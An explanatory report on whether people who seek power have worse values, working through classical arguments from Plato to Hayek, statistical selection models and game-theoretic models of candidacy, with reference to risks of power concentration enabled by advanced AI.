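# Whether people who seek power have worse values, and what follows for power concentration

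## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An old idea in political thought is that the people who most want power are the least fit to have it. Plato argued for a version of it in the fourth century BC. Douglas Adams joked in his novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, in a passage that Mises Wire's *Wisdom on Governance* reprints, that anyone capable of becoming President is for that reason the wrong person for the job. The underlying hypothesis is that power-seeking correlates with worse values. Power-seeking here means effort to gain or keep control over other people or over shared resources, whatever the motive. If power-seekers care less about the welfare of others than the rest of the population does, then the people who end up with power will probably care less too, even if holding office corrupts nobody.

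The values of people who seek power matter more with advanced AI, because it could remove a check on rulers. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse an order, and AI systems able to do that work would remove much of this dependence. This could lead to power concentration, in which a few people who face few checks control decisions that affect everyone. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. It rests largely on gut feeling, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Most of the risk in the estimate involves a head of government, while routes that involve only the leader of an AI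 company add up to about 8%. Heads of government and chief executives have usually come through long contests for their positions, so a group of them would be far from a random sample of humanity.

### Three explanations for one bad police force

Quillette's *Leaders Are Worse Than Average* uses the police as a small-scale example of the problem of power. If a town's police officers bully people more often than its other residents do, three quite different explanations could fit.

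A police department may have bullies in it because bullies apply. Some applicants want to keep the town safe, and others like the idea of carrying a gun and having the law on their side. This is self-selection, a difference between the people who try for power and the people who do not. Or the applicants may be ordinary people, and the department hires and promotes the wrong ones, because an officer who pads his arrest figures looks good when a sergeant's post opens. This is selection by contest, a difference between those who try and win and those who try and lose. Or the recruits may start out as decent as anyone and harden on the job, after years of deference from the public and protection from colleagues. This is change through power, the effect of holding power on the holder's own values or conduct, and it is what people usually mean when they say that power corrupts.

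All three can be true at once, and each would produce the same bad police force, so seeing officers (or senators, or kings) behave badly does not favour any of them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know when the difference appeared, and between whom. If the researcher tests the whole town before a recruitment drive and the later applicants already score worse than everyone else, that is self-selection. If the applicants who are hired scored worse at the outset than those who are rejected, that is selection by contest. If the researcher then follows both groups for ten years, and the officers get worse while the rejected applicants do not, office has probably changed them. The best evidence on whether office changes people would come from a department that chose among its applicants by lottery, because only chance would separate the officers from the rejected applicants. Drafting officers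 by lot from the whole town, as courts draft jurors, would also remove self-selection.

Real data can make it look as if power has changed people's values when it hasn't. If gentle officers resign in disgust, the average officer gets worse every year even though no individual officer has changed, so researchers must follow individuals rather than yearly averages. A harder problem is that power brings opportunity. A man who always wanted to humiliate people but never dared may start once he gets his badge. A before-and-after study of conduct would count him as a case of corruption, even though his values hadn't changed.

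The distinction affects how a town should choose and manage its officers. It should recruit people who would not have thought of applying if the problem is self-selection, and rotate officers out of the job if the work hardens them. The distinction also changes the advice to a decent person. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *Does power corrupt?* that "power corrupts" is a reason to avoid power, while "the corrupt gain power" is a reason to seek it.

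### Plato, Hume, Acton and Hayek on who rules

Writers on this subject often cite the same four authorities as though they agreed. In fact each proposed a different mechanism.

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus claims that justice is whatever benefits the stronger. Socrates answers that a true ruler looks after his subjects' interests, so ruling is a chore that nobody takes on without an incentive, which may be money, honour, or a penalty for refusing. Good people think it shameful to covet money or honour, so they rule only to avoid the penalty, which is chiefly being ruled by someone worse. Socrates adds that in a city of only good men, people would compete to avoid office as hard as they now compete to win it.

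In the seventh book Plato makes this a rule for building a state, which he says is governed best when its rulers are most reluctant to rule. He argues that people who enter public life hungry for private advantage fight over office, and that the fighting ruins both them and the state. His remedy is to compel philosophers to take their turn ruling, because they have a better life to go back to.

Most of Plato's argument is a theory of self-selection, in which how much office attracts people depends on what they already have. His point about fighting is separate, because two rivals who both sincerely wanted to help the city might fight over it just as hard. Eagerness could therefore do damage even if the eager had excellent values. Plato gives no example of a city with reluctant rulers, and his scheme needs someone to compel them to rule. In the dialogue, the founders of an imaginary state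 do this.

In 1741 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave. He thought the maxim "false in fact" but still true in politics, because concern for honour keeps most people fairly honest in private life but restrains them less when they act in a body. A party man can count on his own side's approval whenever he serves its interest, and he soon learns to ignore what the other side thinks of him. Voting adds to the problem because if self-interest sways only the majority of a senate, the whole senate acts as if no member cared about the public. Neither effect requires bad people to seek office. Hume's remedy was to divide power so that each body's separate interest coincides with the public interest.

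Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume's essay, and it still has defenders. In the IEA's *Why do the worst get on top?*, John Meadowcroft grants that not everybody behaves like a knave but argues that relying on rulers' benevolence is too great a risk. However, a constitution designed to restrain knaves works only if those in power leave its safeguards in place. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a careers-advice organisation, raises the possibility that power-seeking people in authority will remove the safeguards that others put in place once they become inconvenient.

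Hume closed by observing that the crown's power belongs to one person, who may have more or less ambition, ability or courage, so the same power can be too great under one monarch and too small under another. He thought large assemblies were steadier because he presumed their members were always nearly equal in capacity and virtue. His argument implies that who the rulers are matters more when power is concentrated in fewer people.

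Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote "power tends to corrupt" in a letter of 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, whose history of the papacy he had reviewed. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, the two men argue over how historians should judge the dead. Creighton wanted to presume that popes and kings did no wrong, while Acton wanted to presume that they did, and more strongly the more power they had. The next line of the letter is "great men are almost always bad men", which an essayist in VQR, an American literary journal, remarked that people invariably leave out. Acton added that this is true even of those who have influence but no authority, and that authority then corrupts them further. He evidently believed that the great are bad before office corrupts them, though he did not explain why.

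Acton's evidence is thin. He mentioned Elizabeth I, who, if the story is true, asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III, who ordered his minister to wipe out a Scottish clan. In the rules for historians that accompany the letter, Acton also held that the final judgement on a person depends on their worst action. By that standard, rulers will look worse than private people even if their characters are identical, because most private people have no power to order a killing.

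In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued that a totalitarian system selects for unscrupulous people. He was answering readers who thought that thugs had taken control of the system in Germany by accident, and that decent people might run it for the common good. In his account, a leader who means to direct a whole society needs a large and united following. He will find it most easily among people with simple and similar tastes, or with no firm convictions, and will hold it together with hatred of an enemy. He must also fill posts that involve spying, deceiving and intimidating. People with ordinary scruples stay away because the work disgusts them and offers nothing they want. Among those who do come forward, the readiness to do bad things becomes "a path to promotion and power".

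Hayek thus combined self-selection with selection by contest, and he spelled out the steps more fully than any of his predecessors. But he was writing about totalitarian states, which he set sharply apart from liberal ones. His argument depends most on the supply of jobs that are bad in themselves, and a town council has few of them. Anyone who applies the chapter's title to elected politicians therefore needs a further argument. The mechanism does suggest that the effect should be strongest where the work demands the most cruelty.

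### What counts as worse values

A person's values are what they would bring about if free to choose, and above all how much weight they give to the welfare of others. People with worse values give it less weight. Someone indifferent to everyone else gives it none, and someone who wants certain people to suffer gives those people's welfare negative weight. The weight can also differ greatly between people. Hayek thought that collectivist movements respect a person only as a member of the group, and a ruler of that kind might give his life for his own nation but starve a neighboring one.

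The condition "if free to choose" makes values hard to observe, because a clerk and a dictator may have the same values but only the dictator can act on them. Unusual values also aren't necessarily worse. Summarising the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, Meadowcroft writes in the IEA article that office may be worth most to people whose preferences differ most from the majority's. That description fits both a would-be tyrant and an abolitionist in a slaveholding society.

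Complaints about bad leaders tend to run together four things.

- **Goals** are the outcomes that a person wants, and they come closest to values in the strict sense.
- **Honesty** is telling the truth when a lie would pay.
- **Restraint** is willingness to keep to rules when breaking them would serve one's goals.
- **Competence** is the ability to get what one is after. It has no moral direction of its own, and makes a kind ruler more useful and a cruel one more dangerous.

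Real people can have one of these without the other. Hayek insisted that most supporters of totalitarian movements acted from unselfish devotion to an ideal, and that this devotion led them to approve of terrible deeds. Cotra writes that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was plainly willing to lie and cheat, but that much of the danger he posed came from an ideology he sincerely held.

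The same gap between goals and restraint appears in arguments about AI. In an August 2026 interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he feared that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling the technology. He thought the wish to protect the world from AI might bring this about, because frightened people will give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei of the rival company Anthropic, who favours more government regulation. Both men run companies that could end up among the handful, so neither is neutral about the other. Still, it is coherent to worry about people who have good goals but too little restraint, and a test of goals alone would not identify them.

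Researchers mostly measure what is easy to measure. For example, they test honesty by letting officials earn money by misreporting a die roll, and they use exam results as some evidence of competence. Neither is direct evidence of what someone would do with control of a country, because a politician who lies about a die roll may still want good hospitals for everyone. A finding about one component is evidence about another only if the two are correlated in the population, which also needs checking. The relative importance of the components also depends on the setting. Working courts, rivals and elections block much of what a ruler with bad goals would like to do. If nobody can block the ruler, the outcome depends mainly on his goals and on whether he has enough restraint to give power back.

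### The case for a positive correlation

People also seek power to do good. Cotra observes that Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela, like nearly everyone famous for doing a great deal of good, probably tried to gain power so that they could do more of it. *Leaders Are Worse Than Average* concedes that some power-seekers may be like this. Plato himself argues that good men take office because they fear being ruled by someone worse. If that fear is common enough, the candidates could be better than the population they come from.

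Altruists may have more reason than selfish people to seek power. Someone who cares about millions of strangers has a great deal to gain from running a health ministry, whereas someone who wants a large house can get one more easily in business. Meadowcroft's IEA article gives a reason to expect the reverse. People who want to help others may not care enough about holding office to spend years winning it, while those who want to wield power for personal gain may have to hold it themselves. For example, someone who wants hospitals is content for others to build them, but someone who wants to be obeyed has to give the orders. Which reason is stronger depends a good deal on whether altruists trust the people who would otherwise hold the office.

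Contests for power might also favour good people. Although Hamilton used Hume's maxim, he expected the American method of election to fill the presidency with "characters pre-eminent for ability and virtue". An essay in Quillette quotes this and contrasts it with Richard Nixon, Bill Clinton and Donald Trump. But the same essay describes Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama as relatively decent, and a few examples cannot settle the question either way.

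The sign of the correlation is an empirical question, and it may differ between settings. It could be negative among recruits to a secret police and positive among volunteers for an unpaid parish council. Its size also matters. The expected gap in values grows as selection gets stricter, so a correlation too weak to notice on the council could still make a large difference among people who are one in a million.

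## Probability models of who ends up with power

Given the correlation between values and power-seeking and a few assumptions, we can calculate how far that correlation shifts the values of rulers. The figures below are this report's own calculations, and the correlations in them are illustrations rather than measurements.

The model gives every adult two scores. The first, V, measures their values before they have held any power, so the model leaves out any effect of power on values. The second, P, combines everything that decides whether they get power, including drive, ability and luck. The scores are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that a plot of one against the other looks like an oval cloud around a straight line. Their correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and a negative r means that people with higher power scores tend to have worse values. A person gets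 power if and only if their P exceeds a threshold t.

This model selects rulers by their power score, and because values are correlated with that score, the selection also changes the rulers' average values. William Greene describes a similar case in *Limited Dependent Variables*, from his econometrics textbook. A survey of incomes admits only people with a net worth of at least $500,000. Some respondents may earn little, but because income is correlated with wealth, their average income is a misleading estimate of the national average. Greene calls this incidental truncation.

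### The average winner

Both scores are in standard deviations from the population mean. (About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two.) Because the scores are jointly normal, a person's V equals r times their P, plus a remainder that is independent of P and averages zero. With r = −0.3, people with a power score of 2 have an average V of −0.6. The winners' average V is therefore r times their average P.

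That leaves the winners' average P. The slope of the standard bell curve at any point x equals −x times its height there. Adding up x times the height from t outwards therefore gives exactly the height at t, and dividing by the share of people beyond t turns that total into an average. Statisticians call the result the inverse Mills ratio and write it λ(t) = φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)), where φ(t) is the height of the curve at t and 1 − Φ(t) is the share of people above t. With V back in its original units, where it has mean μ and standard deviation σ, this gives the formula in Greene's textbook:

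average V among people with P above t = μ + r × σ × λ(t)

The average winner's values differ from the average person's by the correlation between values and power score, times the spread of values, times the winners' average distance above the mean power score.

For the top 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The height of the curve there is 0.0267, and dividing that by 0.01 gives an average power score of 2.67. If r is −0.3, multiplying it by 2.67 puts the winners' average V 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. The other entries here are calculated the same way and are all in standard deviations.

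| Share who get power | Their average P | Average V if r = −0.1 | Average V if r = −0.3 | Average V if r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | −0.18 | −0.53 | −0.88 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | −0.27 | −0.80 | −1.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | −0.34 | −1.01 | −1.68 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.95 | −0.49 | −1.48 | −2.47 |

The gap grows slowly as selection gets stricter. Selecting one person in a million instead of one in a hundred is ten thousand times as strict, but it does not quite double the gap. Selecting one in ten already produces more than a third of the one-in-a-million gap, so people in merely competitive jobs can show a good part of whatever gap exists among heads of state.

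At r = −0.3, the average one-in-a-million winner has worse values than most people, but not extraordinarily bad ones. Their V of −1.48 is at about the seventh percentile, so in a country of 100 million people, roughly seven million have worse values. About one in five of the top 1% have better values than the average citizen, as do about 6% of the one-in-a-million group.

The formula also works backwards, from a selected group to the population it came from. Greene applies it to a newspaper report that 2% of American households made at least $100,000 and that those households averaged $142,000. Assuming that the logarithm of income is normally distributed, he estimates a national average of $25,554, close to the official figure of about $25,000. The same method could be applied to values. Suppose a good test of values put the 535 members of the US Congress half a standard deviation below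 the average adult. They make up about two in a million of the adult population, so the implied correlation between power and good values would be only about −0.1. A sizeable gap at the top can therefore exist even when the correlation is so weak that hardly anyone would notice it among their neighbours.

### The worst winners

For many purposes, extreme cases matter more than the average. A ruler who is slightly less generous than the typical citizen may do little harm, but one who enjoys other people's suffering could do an enormous amount.

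With r = −0.3, about 10.5% of the top 1% fall more than two standard deviations below the mean in values, compared with about 2.3% of the population. People this bad are therefore between four and five times as common in the top 1%, even though that group's average is less than one standard deviation below the population's. The ratio is larger for people with even worse values. Those more than three standard deviations below the mean make up about one in 740 of the population, one in 92 of the top 1% and one in 18 of the one-in-a-million group. If people like that do nearly all the harm that rulers do, the expected harm from a one-in-a-million ruler is about 40 times that from a randomly chosen citizen in the same post.

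Exceptionally good people also become scarce. One person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean, but in the top 1% fewer than one in 500 is. A weaker correlation makes these effects smaller but doesn't remove them. At r = −0.1, about one in 25 of the top 1% is more than two standard deviations below the mean, as is about one in 15 of the one-in-a-million group.

These chances matter more as the number of rulers falls, which makes Hume's remark about kings and assemblies somewhat more precise. Selection on P barely narrows the spread of V. At r = −0.3, the standard deviation of V among the top 1% is still 0.96 of the population's. An assembly of 500 people drawn from that group would almost always have an average V close to −0.8. A single ruler drawn from it could easily be a decent person, but has a one in ten chance of being very bad. With five rulers, the chance that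 at least one is very bad rises to about 43%. That is worse than having one ruler if any of the five can act alone, but probably better if the other four can stop a bad one.

### A different sign, and more luck

All of these results depend on the sign of r, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect one sign over the other. If r is zero, the winners have the same values as everyone else, however strict the selection. If altruists are more inclined to seek office and r is +0.3, every figure in the table's r = −0.3 column is the same size but in the opposite direction, and fewer than one in 500 of the top 1% are very bad people.

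The size of r depends on what determines power scores. Suppose drive has a correlation of −0.3 with values, while ability and luck have none. Then r, the correlation between V and the power score, is −0.3 times the correlation between drive and the power score. If drive accounts for half of the variation in power scores, r is −0.21 and the top 1% by power average 0.57 standard deviations below the mean on V. If drive accounts for a tenth, r is about −0.095 and the gap is 0.25. So if high office goes mainly to talented or lucky people, the gap should be small, even if people with more drive for power have worse values.

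Besides diluting the correlation, luck can eliminate the gap in average values at the very top. In a model where one person in 10,000 receives a windfall that outranks any amount of striving, such as inheriting a throne, the size of the windfall determines the order among those who get one. If r is −0.3 for everyone else, the gap first widens as selection gets stricter: the top 10% average about 0.53 standard deviations below the mean, the top 1% about 0.79, and the top one in 1,000 about 0.92. But the top one in 10,000 are all people with windfalls, so their average V is zero.

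Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out the general version. They asked how hard one should optimise a flawed measurement, which they modelled as the sum of the thing one wants and an independent error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The essay's appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that if the error's tail is heavy enough, and sufficiently heavier than that of the thing wanted, selecting for extremely high totals raises only the error and leaves the average of the thing wanted where it would have been with no selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, later studied the same distinction between heavy and light tails in the training of AI models on human feedback.

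The model of choosing a product by an imperfect measure also applies to power, with appetite for power in place of quality and luck in place of measurement error. If luck is heavy-tailed and appetite is not, the most powerful people in the world have ordinary appetites and so, on average, ordinary values. This is reassuring, though the equivalent result is catastrophic for someone trying to choose a good product. If instead a few people have an extreme appetite for power and luck varies only modestly, those few people end up with the most power. Fortunes and company sizes do have heavy tails, which makes heavy-tailed luck plausible in business, but a lopsided distribution of outcomes does not by itself prove that luck produced it.

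### What happens to the correlation at the extremes

Even if people who seek power tend to have worse values, it doesn't follow that the most powerful person is among the worst people alive, though people sometimes make that inference. Gregory Lewis (2014) explains why in *Why the tails come apart*. Professional basketball players in the US average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet thousands of taller American men do not play professionally. Height helps, but so do agility and coordination, and very few people are exceptional in all three.

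His toy model makes wealth the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, two independent traits that count equally. If ten people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, probably none of them is also two above in conscientiousness. Around 500 people are three above in intelligence, and among so many there will be some who are. Those people end up richest. By the same reasoning, the person with the greatest hunger for power is unlikely to be the most powerful, and the most powerful person is unlikely to be the cruellest. Lewis also points out that someone four standard deviations out on one trait should be only about two out on another if the traits correlate at 0.5. (He calls the 0.5 an R-square, but the sum is right for an ordinary correlation.)

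In the joint normal model, the expected V falls linearly as P rises, even though the two extremes rarely coincide in one person. But the linearity is an assumption, and any statement about one person in a million depends mostly on it.

Suppose that drive for power is unrelated to values among most people, but that above a power score of 2, each further standard deviation of P lowers average V by 0.6. Perhaps people who want to rule a country have worse values on average, while people who want to head a department do not. Hayek's argument about posts that require cruelty would also imply a steeper decline near the top. With these numbers, the correlation between P and V across the whole population would be about −0.01, which almost any survey would report as zero. But the top 1% by P would average 0.4 standard deviations below the mean on V, and the top one in a million about 1.8.

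Suppose instead that the line slopes at −0.3 up to a power score of 2 and is flat after that, because extra power then reflects only talent and accident. The population correlation is about −0.29. The top 1% and the one-in-a-million group both average 0.6 below the mean, so presidents are no worse on average than governors. A survey of the general public would find a fairly strong correlation here and none in the previous case, even though that case produces much worse rulers.

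### Wanting power, winning it and keeping it

A single threshold also reduces a long process to one step. In *How many politicians are psychopaths?*, published in The Garden of Forking Paths, the political scientist Brian Klaas describes three hurdles: seeking power, obtaining it and keeping it. He thinks the first stops most people. When he asks lecture audiences who would trade careers with a member of Congress or Parliament, few raise their hands. In his view, each hurdle removes decent people disproportionately, because modest people don't put themselves forward, contests favour the manipulative, and rivals drive out those unwilling to fight.

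Suppose each person has three power scores, one per hurdle, that are unrelated to each other in the population. The shifts in V then add up. If one person in ten seriously wants office, and wanting it correlates with values at −0.3, the average V among them is −0.53. If one in a hundred of those people wins, and winning has nothing to do with values, the average doesn't change. If half of the winners then survive in office, with a correlation of −0.1, the average falls by another 0.08, to −0.61. Only one person in 2,000 gets through all three hurdles, and treating them as a single filter with a correlation of −0.3 would give −1.07. Multiplying the odds against becoming president into one number exaggerates the effect, because most of the selection in this example happens at the stage where success is unrelated to values.

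If Klaas is right that decent people are also less likely to win the contest, say with a correlation of −0.3, the total becomes −1.41. But a contest could also favour decent people, and a correlation of +0.2 at the one-in-a-hundred stage adds 0.53, which cancels the whole effect of less decent people being more likely to want the job. A weak preference for decency in the election can offset a stronger bias against it among the candidates because the election is more selective. Different stages do seem to have opposite effects for some traits, as Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Ren report in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (2023).

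The calculation changes if the same trait helps at every stage. People who have passed a strict filter on drive differ little in drive. By Greene's formula for the variance, the top 1% on a normally distributed trait have less than a tenth of the population's variance in it. Other factors, which may or may not be related to values, will therefore mostly decide a second contest among them.

### A wider spread of values

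The formula multiplies the correlation by σ, the spread of values, so doubling the spread doubles the gap. A population with better average values than another can therefore still produce worse rulers if its values vary more.

Two hypothetical countries both have r = −0.3. In the first, V has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a better mean, 0.5, but a standard deviation of 2. If the top 1% hold power, their average V is −0.8 in the first country and −1.1 in the second. If only the top one in a million hold power, the averages are about −1.5 and −2.5. The second country has better rulers on average only if at least about one adult in eight shares power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson uses a threshold across a narrow and a wide distribution to compare takeovers by humans and by AI systems. He then corrects this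 picture, because willingness to seize power depends more on restraint than on goals.

If rulers become dangerous below some fixed level of V, the same correlation also produces more dangerous rulers in a society whose members differ more in values. For example, if that level is −2, raising the standard deviation of values from 1 to 1.5 raises the dangerous share of the population from about 2.3% to 9.1%, and the dangerous share of the top 1% from about 10% to 29%.

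### How selection misleads people who study winners

Ability and scrupulousness may be unrelated in the population and still be negatively correlated among people who hold office. Suppose that voters reward both traits and a candidate needs a high combined total to win. A winner who is weak in one trait must then be strong in the other. Among winners, the more able therefore tend to be less scrupulous, and an observer of parliament might wrongly conclude that ability makes people less scrupulous.

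Statisticians call this collider bias. When two separate causes (here, ability and scruple) affect the same outcome (winning), looking only at people with that outcome creates a correlation between the causes. A reader's comment under Lewis's essay gives the example of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Math and verbal scores are positively correlated across all test-takers, but they can be negatively correlated within a single college because its students were admitted with roughly the same total score.

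The effect can be large, but it shrinks as luck matters more. If power depends equally on ability and scruple and on nothing else, the correlation between the two traits among the most powerful 1% is −0.82. If luck matters as much as each trait, the correlation is −0.43. If luck accounts for 80% of the variation in power and the two traits split the rest equally, it is −0.10.

In a contest that punishes scruples, talent and decency instead appear to go together among the winners. Scrupulous winners needed exceptional ability to overcome their handicap, while mediocre winners got in by being ruthless. Someone who admires the ablest statesmen of a brutal regime for their relative humanity may be seeing this effect.

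A related problem is that studies comparing office-holders only with one another understate the correlation between V and P. If the correlation is −0.3 in the population, it shrinks to about −0.10 among the top 1% in P, because they differ so little in P. A researcher who found that senior senators have only slightly worse values than junior ones could not conclude that senators' values resemble the public's without also comparing senators with people outside the Senate.

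### Two types of people and Bayes' rule

Some writers think in types rather than scores, and ask how many rulers are psychopaths or would-be tyrants. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, handles this without any bell curves. Let b be the share of bad people in the population, p the probability that a bad person reaches power, and q the probability that anyone else does. Then:

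share of bad people among the powerful = (b × p) / (b × p + (1 − b) × q)

The odds that a powerful person is bad equal the odds for a random person multiplied by p/q. If one person in a hundred is bad, the starting odds are 1 to 99. If bad people are ten times as likely as others to reach power (p/q = 10), the odds become 10 to 99, and about 9% of the powerful are bad. The share rises to about 20% if bad people are 25 times as likely to reach power, and to just over half if they are 100 times as likely.

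The difficulty of reaching a position does not by itself affect the probability that a bad person holds it. A post that one person in a million attains is more likely to have a bad occupant than a seat on the parish council only if bad people have a greater relative advantage in reaching it. The normal model implies that they do. At r = −0.3, people more than two standard deviations below the mean in values are about five times as likely as everyone else to reach the top 1%, and about 18 times as likely to reach the top one in a million.

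When people must pass several hurdles to reach power, each hurdle multiplies the odds that those who remain are bad by the ratio of bad people's chance of passing to decent people's. A researcher would have to estimate each ratio among people who passed the earlier hurdles. If bad people are twice as likely as decent people to pass each of three hurdles, they are eight times as likely to reach power. Because only the ratio matters, doubling decent people's chance of reaching power changes the odds as much as halving bad people's chance. If decent people never try, all rulers are bad, however rare bad people are. The same rule applies to the person doing the calculation, if that person wants power.

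Bayes' rule also helps to check published claims. Klaas writes that estimates of psychopaths' share of leaders range from four to a hundred times their share of the public, with some of the best studies near 25 times. A factor of a hundred is impossible if psychopaths make up more than 1% of the public, because it would require more psychopaths among leaders than there are leaders. If one person in a hundred is a psychopath, a factor of 25 would make one leader in four a psychopath. These figures depend heavily on where a study sets the cutoff for counting someone as a psychopath, and a trait that varies by degree has no natural cutoff.

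### Inputs that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured r, because researchers have only indirect tests of values. An imperfect test usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If a questionnaire correlates at 0.5 with true values, and its errors are unrelated to power-seeking, a measured correlation of −0.1 implies a true correlation of −0.2, which doubles the expected gap at every level of selection. But the errors may well be related to power-seeking. Ambitious people have more reason to present themselves as kind, though some may be more willing to admit to ruthlessness because they are proud of it.

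Researchers also don't know how much drive, ability and luck each contribute to reaching high office, or what the tails of their distributions look like. A survey of the public could not measure the tails, because even a sample of 100,000 people will usually include nobody who is one in a million. Researchers would have to test rulers, who are few and have little reason to cooperate.

Selection strength depends on who the actual candidates were. If the only candidates for a throne in a country of ten million are a thousand aristocrats, the winner is one in a thousand, not one in ten million. At r = −0.3, this makes the expected gap about 1.0 instead of about 1.6. The aristocrats may also differ from everybody else to begin with.

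The last missing input is a way to translate standard deviations in values into consequences. At r = −0.3, the average one-in-a-million ruler has values at about the seventh percentile. How alarming that is depends on what people at that percentile would do if nobody could stop them, which is hard to know because almost none of them are ever in that position.

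## Economic models of who runs for office and who wins

The probability models treated the correlation between values and power as fixed, but it depends on who chooses to seek power. That choice depends in turn on what the post pays, what a campaign costs, what the law forbids and who else might get the job. For example, a decent woman may leave the parish council to neighbours she trusts, but run for it herself if a crook enters the race. Changing the salary or the penalty for taking bribes can therefore change the correlation, and perhaps its sign, even if everyone's values stay the same.

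Economists study such choices with game theory. They look for an equilibrium, a situation in which each person's choice is the best one available given what everyone else is doing. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions about motives, and most of the models below use no data. They are still useful for finding out which common beliefs about politicians follow from plausible premises.

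### Why the incentive to run is U-shaped

Bernheim and Kartik (2010), in *Candidates, Character, and Corruption*, gave potential candidates two traits, each running from 0 to 1. Public spirit is the weight a person gives to other citizens' welfare, which is what "values" means here. Honesty is how much it would hurt the person to take money from a special interest. At the extremes, Saints have the maximum of both traits and Scoundrels have the minimum of both. Sell-Outs are public-spirited but dishonest, and Principled Egoists are honest but care only about themselves.

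Anyone who runs pays a campaign cost. Voters cannot see character, so every candidate has the same chance of winning. The winner, called the governor, receives a salary, enjoys the pleasures of office, and decides how hard to work at providing a public good, such as schools. A lobby then asks for a wasteful project funded by a tax on every citizen. The governor agrees if the lobby would gain more from the project than the governor would lose by agreeing. The governor's loss includes the tax, any concern for other taxpayers, and guilt or legal penalties. The two then split the difference between the lobby's gain and the governor's loss.

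A potential candidate compares governing with leaving the job to an average rival. Somebody with no public spirit wants the salary and the bribes. A very public-spirited person wants to replace a mediocre government with a good one, and values the benefit to everyone else as well as to himself. A person in the middle has less to gain on both counts, because he would govern about as well as the rival and feels some of the harm that the lobby's project does.

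A governor with public spirit a provides the amount x of the public good that maximises (1 + a)x minus the cost of the effort. If a rises slightly, the governor's best attainable payoff rises at the rate x. More public-spirited governors choose a larger x, so the payoff rises faster as a increases. Leaving the job to rivals of average quality y is worth (1 + a)y, which rises at a constant rate. The difference between the two payoffs is therefore U-shaped in a, provided that y lies between what the least and the most public-spirited governors would deliver. Plotted against a, the income from the lobby also bends upwards.

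Round numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that providing x costs the governor x²/2, the lobby's project costs each citizen 0.2, and its value to the lobby is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The governor gets half of any surplus from a deal, the salary and perks are worth 1.5, and nobody enforces the law against corruption. A governor's quality is the amount of the public good minus the expected tax for the project. If the rivals' average quality is 1.43, the model gives these figures:

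| Type | Public spirit | Honesty | Quality as governor | Gain from governing instead of an average rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| Sell-Out | 1 | 0 | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Dishonest, halfway in public spirit | 0.5 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.60 |
| Scoundrel | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Principled Egoist | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The Saint would be the best governor but has less to gain than the Sell-Out, because she would turn the lobby down.

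When the cost of running is low, this small difference determines who runs. If a campaign costs 0.01, Sell-Outs and Scoundrels keep entering until there are about 73 of them, when a one-in-73 chance of gaining 0.73 just covers the cost. The same chance of gaining only 0.64 is not enough for a Saint to run. Bernheim and Kartik prove more generally that in races with more than one candidate, as the cost of running approaches zero, every candidate's honesty approaches the minimum, and every candidate's public spirit approaches either the minimum or the maximum.

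Usually both Scoundrels and Sell-Outs run. If all the candidates were Scoundrels, government would be so bad that Sell-Outs would gain more from running than Scoundrels would. If all were Sell-Outs, government would be good enough that Scoundrels would gain more. In the example, the two gain equally when about 57% of the candidates are Sell-Outs, which makes the average quality 1.43.

This pool is very different from the one in the bell-curve model, where selection shifted the average and slightly narrowed the spread. If public spirit is spread evenly through the population, its average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.29. Among the candidates, the average is 0.57 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Candidates care about other people slightly more than the public does on average, yet more than two in five of them don't care at all. A survey that tested only for a straight-line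 relationship between kindness and political ambition could miss this split completely. In a country with one powerful office, the ruler's values would swing widely from one election to the next, while the ruler's dishonesty stayed constant.

Expensive campaigns produce a duller field, with fewer candidates of middling quality. If the candidates overall were very good, some would drop out, seeing no need to run, and if they were very bad, outsiders would enter. These limits on the field's overall quality tend to make public spirit and honesty negatively correlated among candidates even if they are unrelated in the population, much as in the cases of collider bias above.

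### What pay and enforcement do to the pool

Bernheim and Kartik find that punishing corruption can lower the quality of government when the number of candidates is fixed.

In the same example with two candidates and a campaign cost of 0.25, the worst pair that no outsider would challenge has an average quality of 1.42. Adding an extra legal penalty of 0.3 for selling out makes any given governor sell out less often. But it also makes office less attractive to Scoundrels and Sell-Outs, the outsiders with the most to gain from running. A worse pair can therefore go unchallenged, and the minimum average quality falls to 1.39. Raising the salary by 0.1 instead lifts the minimum to 1.51, because outsiders will then challenge pairs they would otherwise have tolerated.

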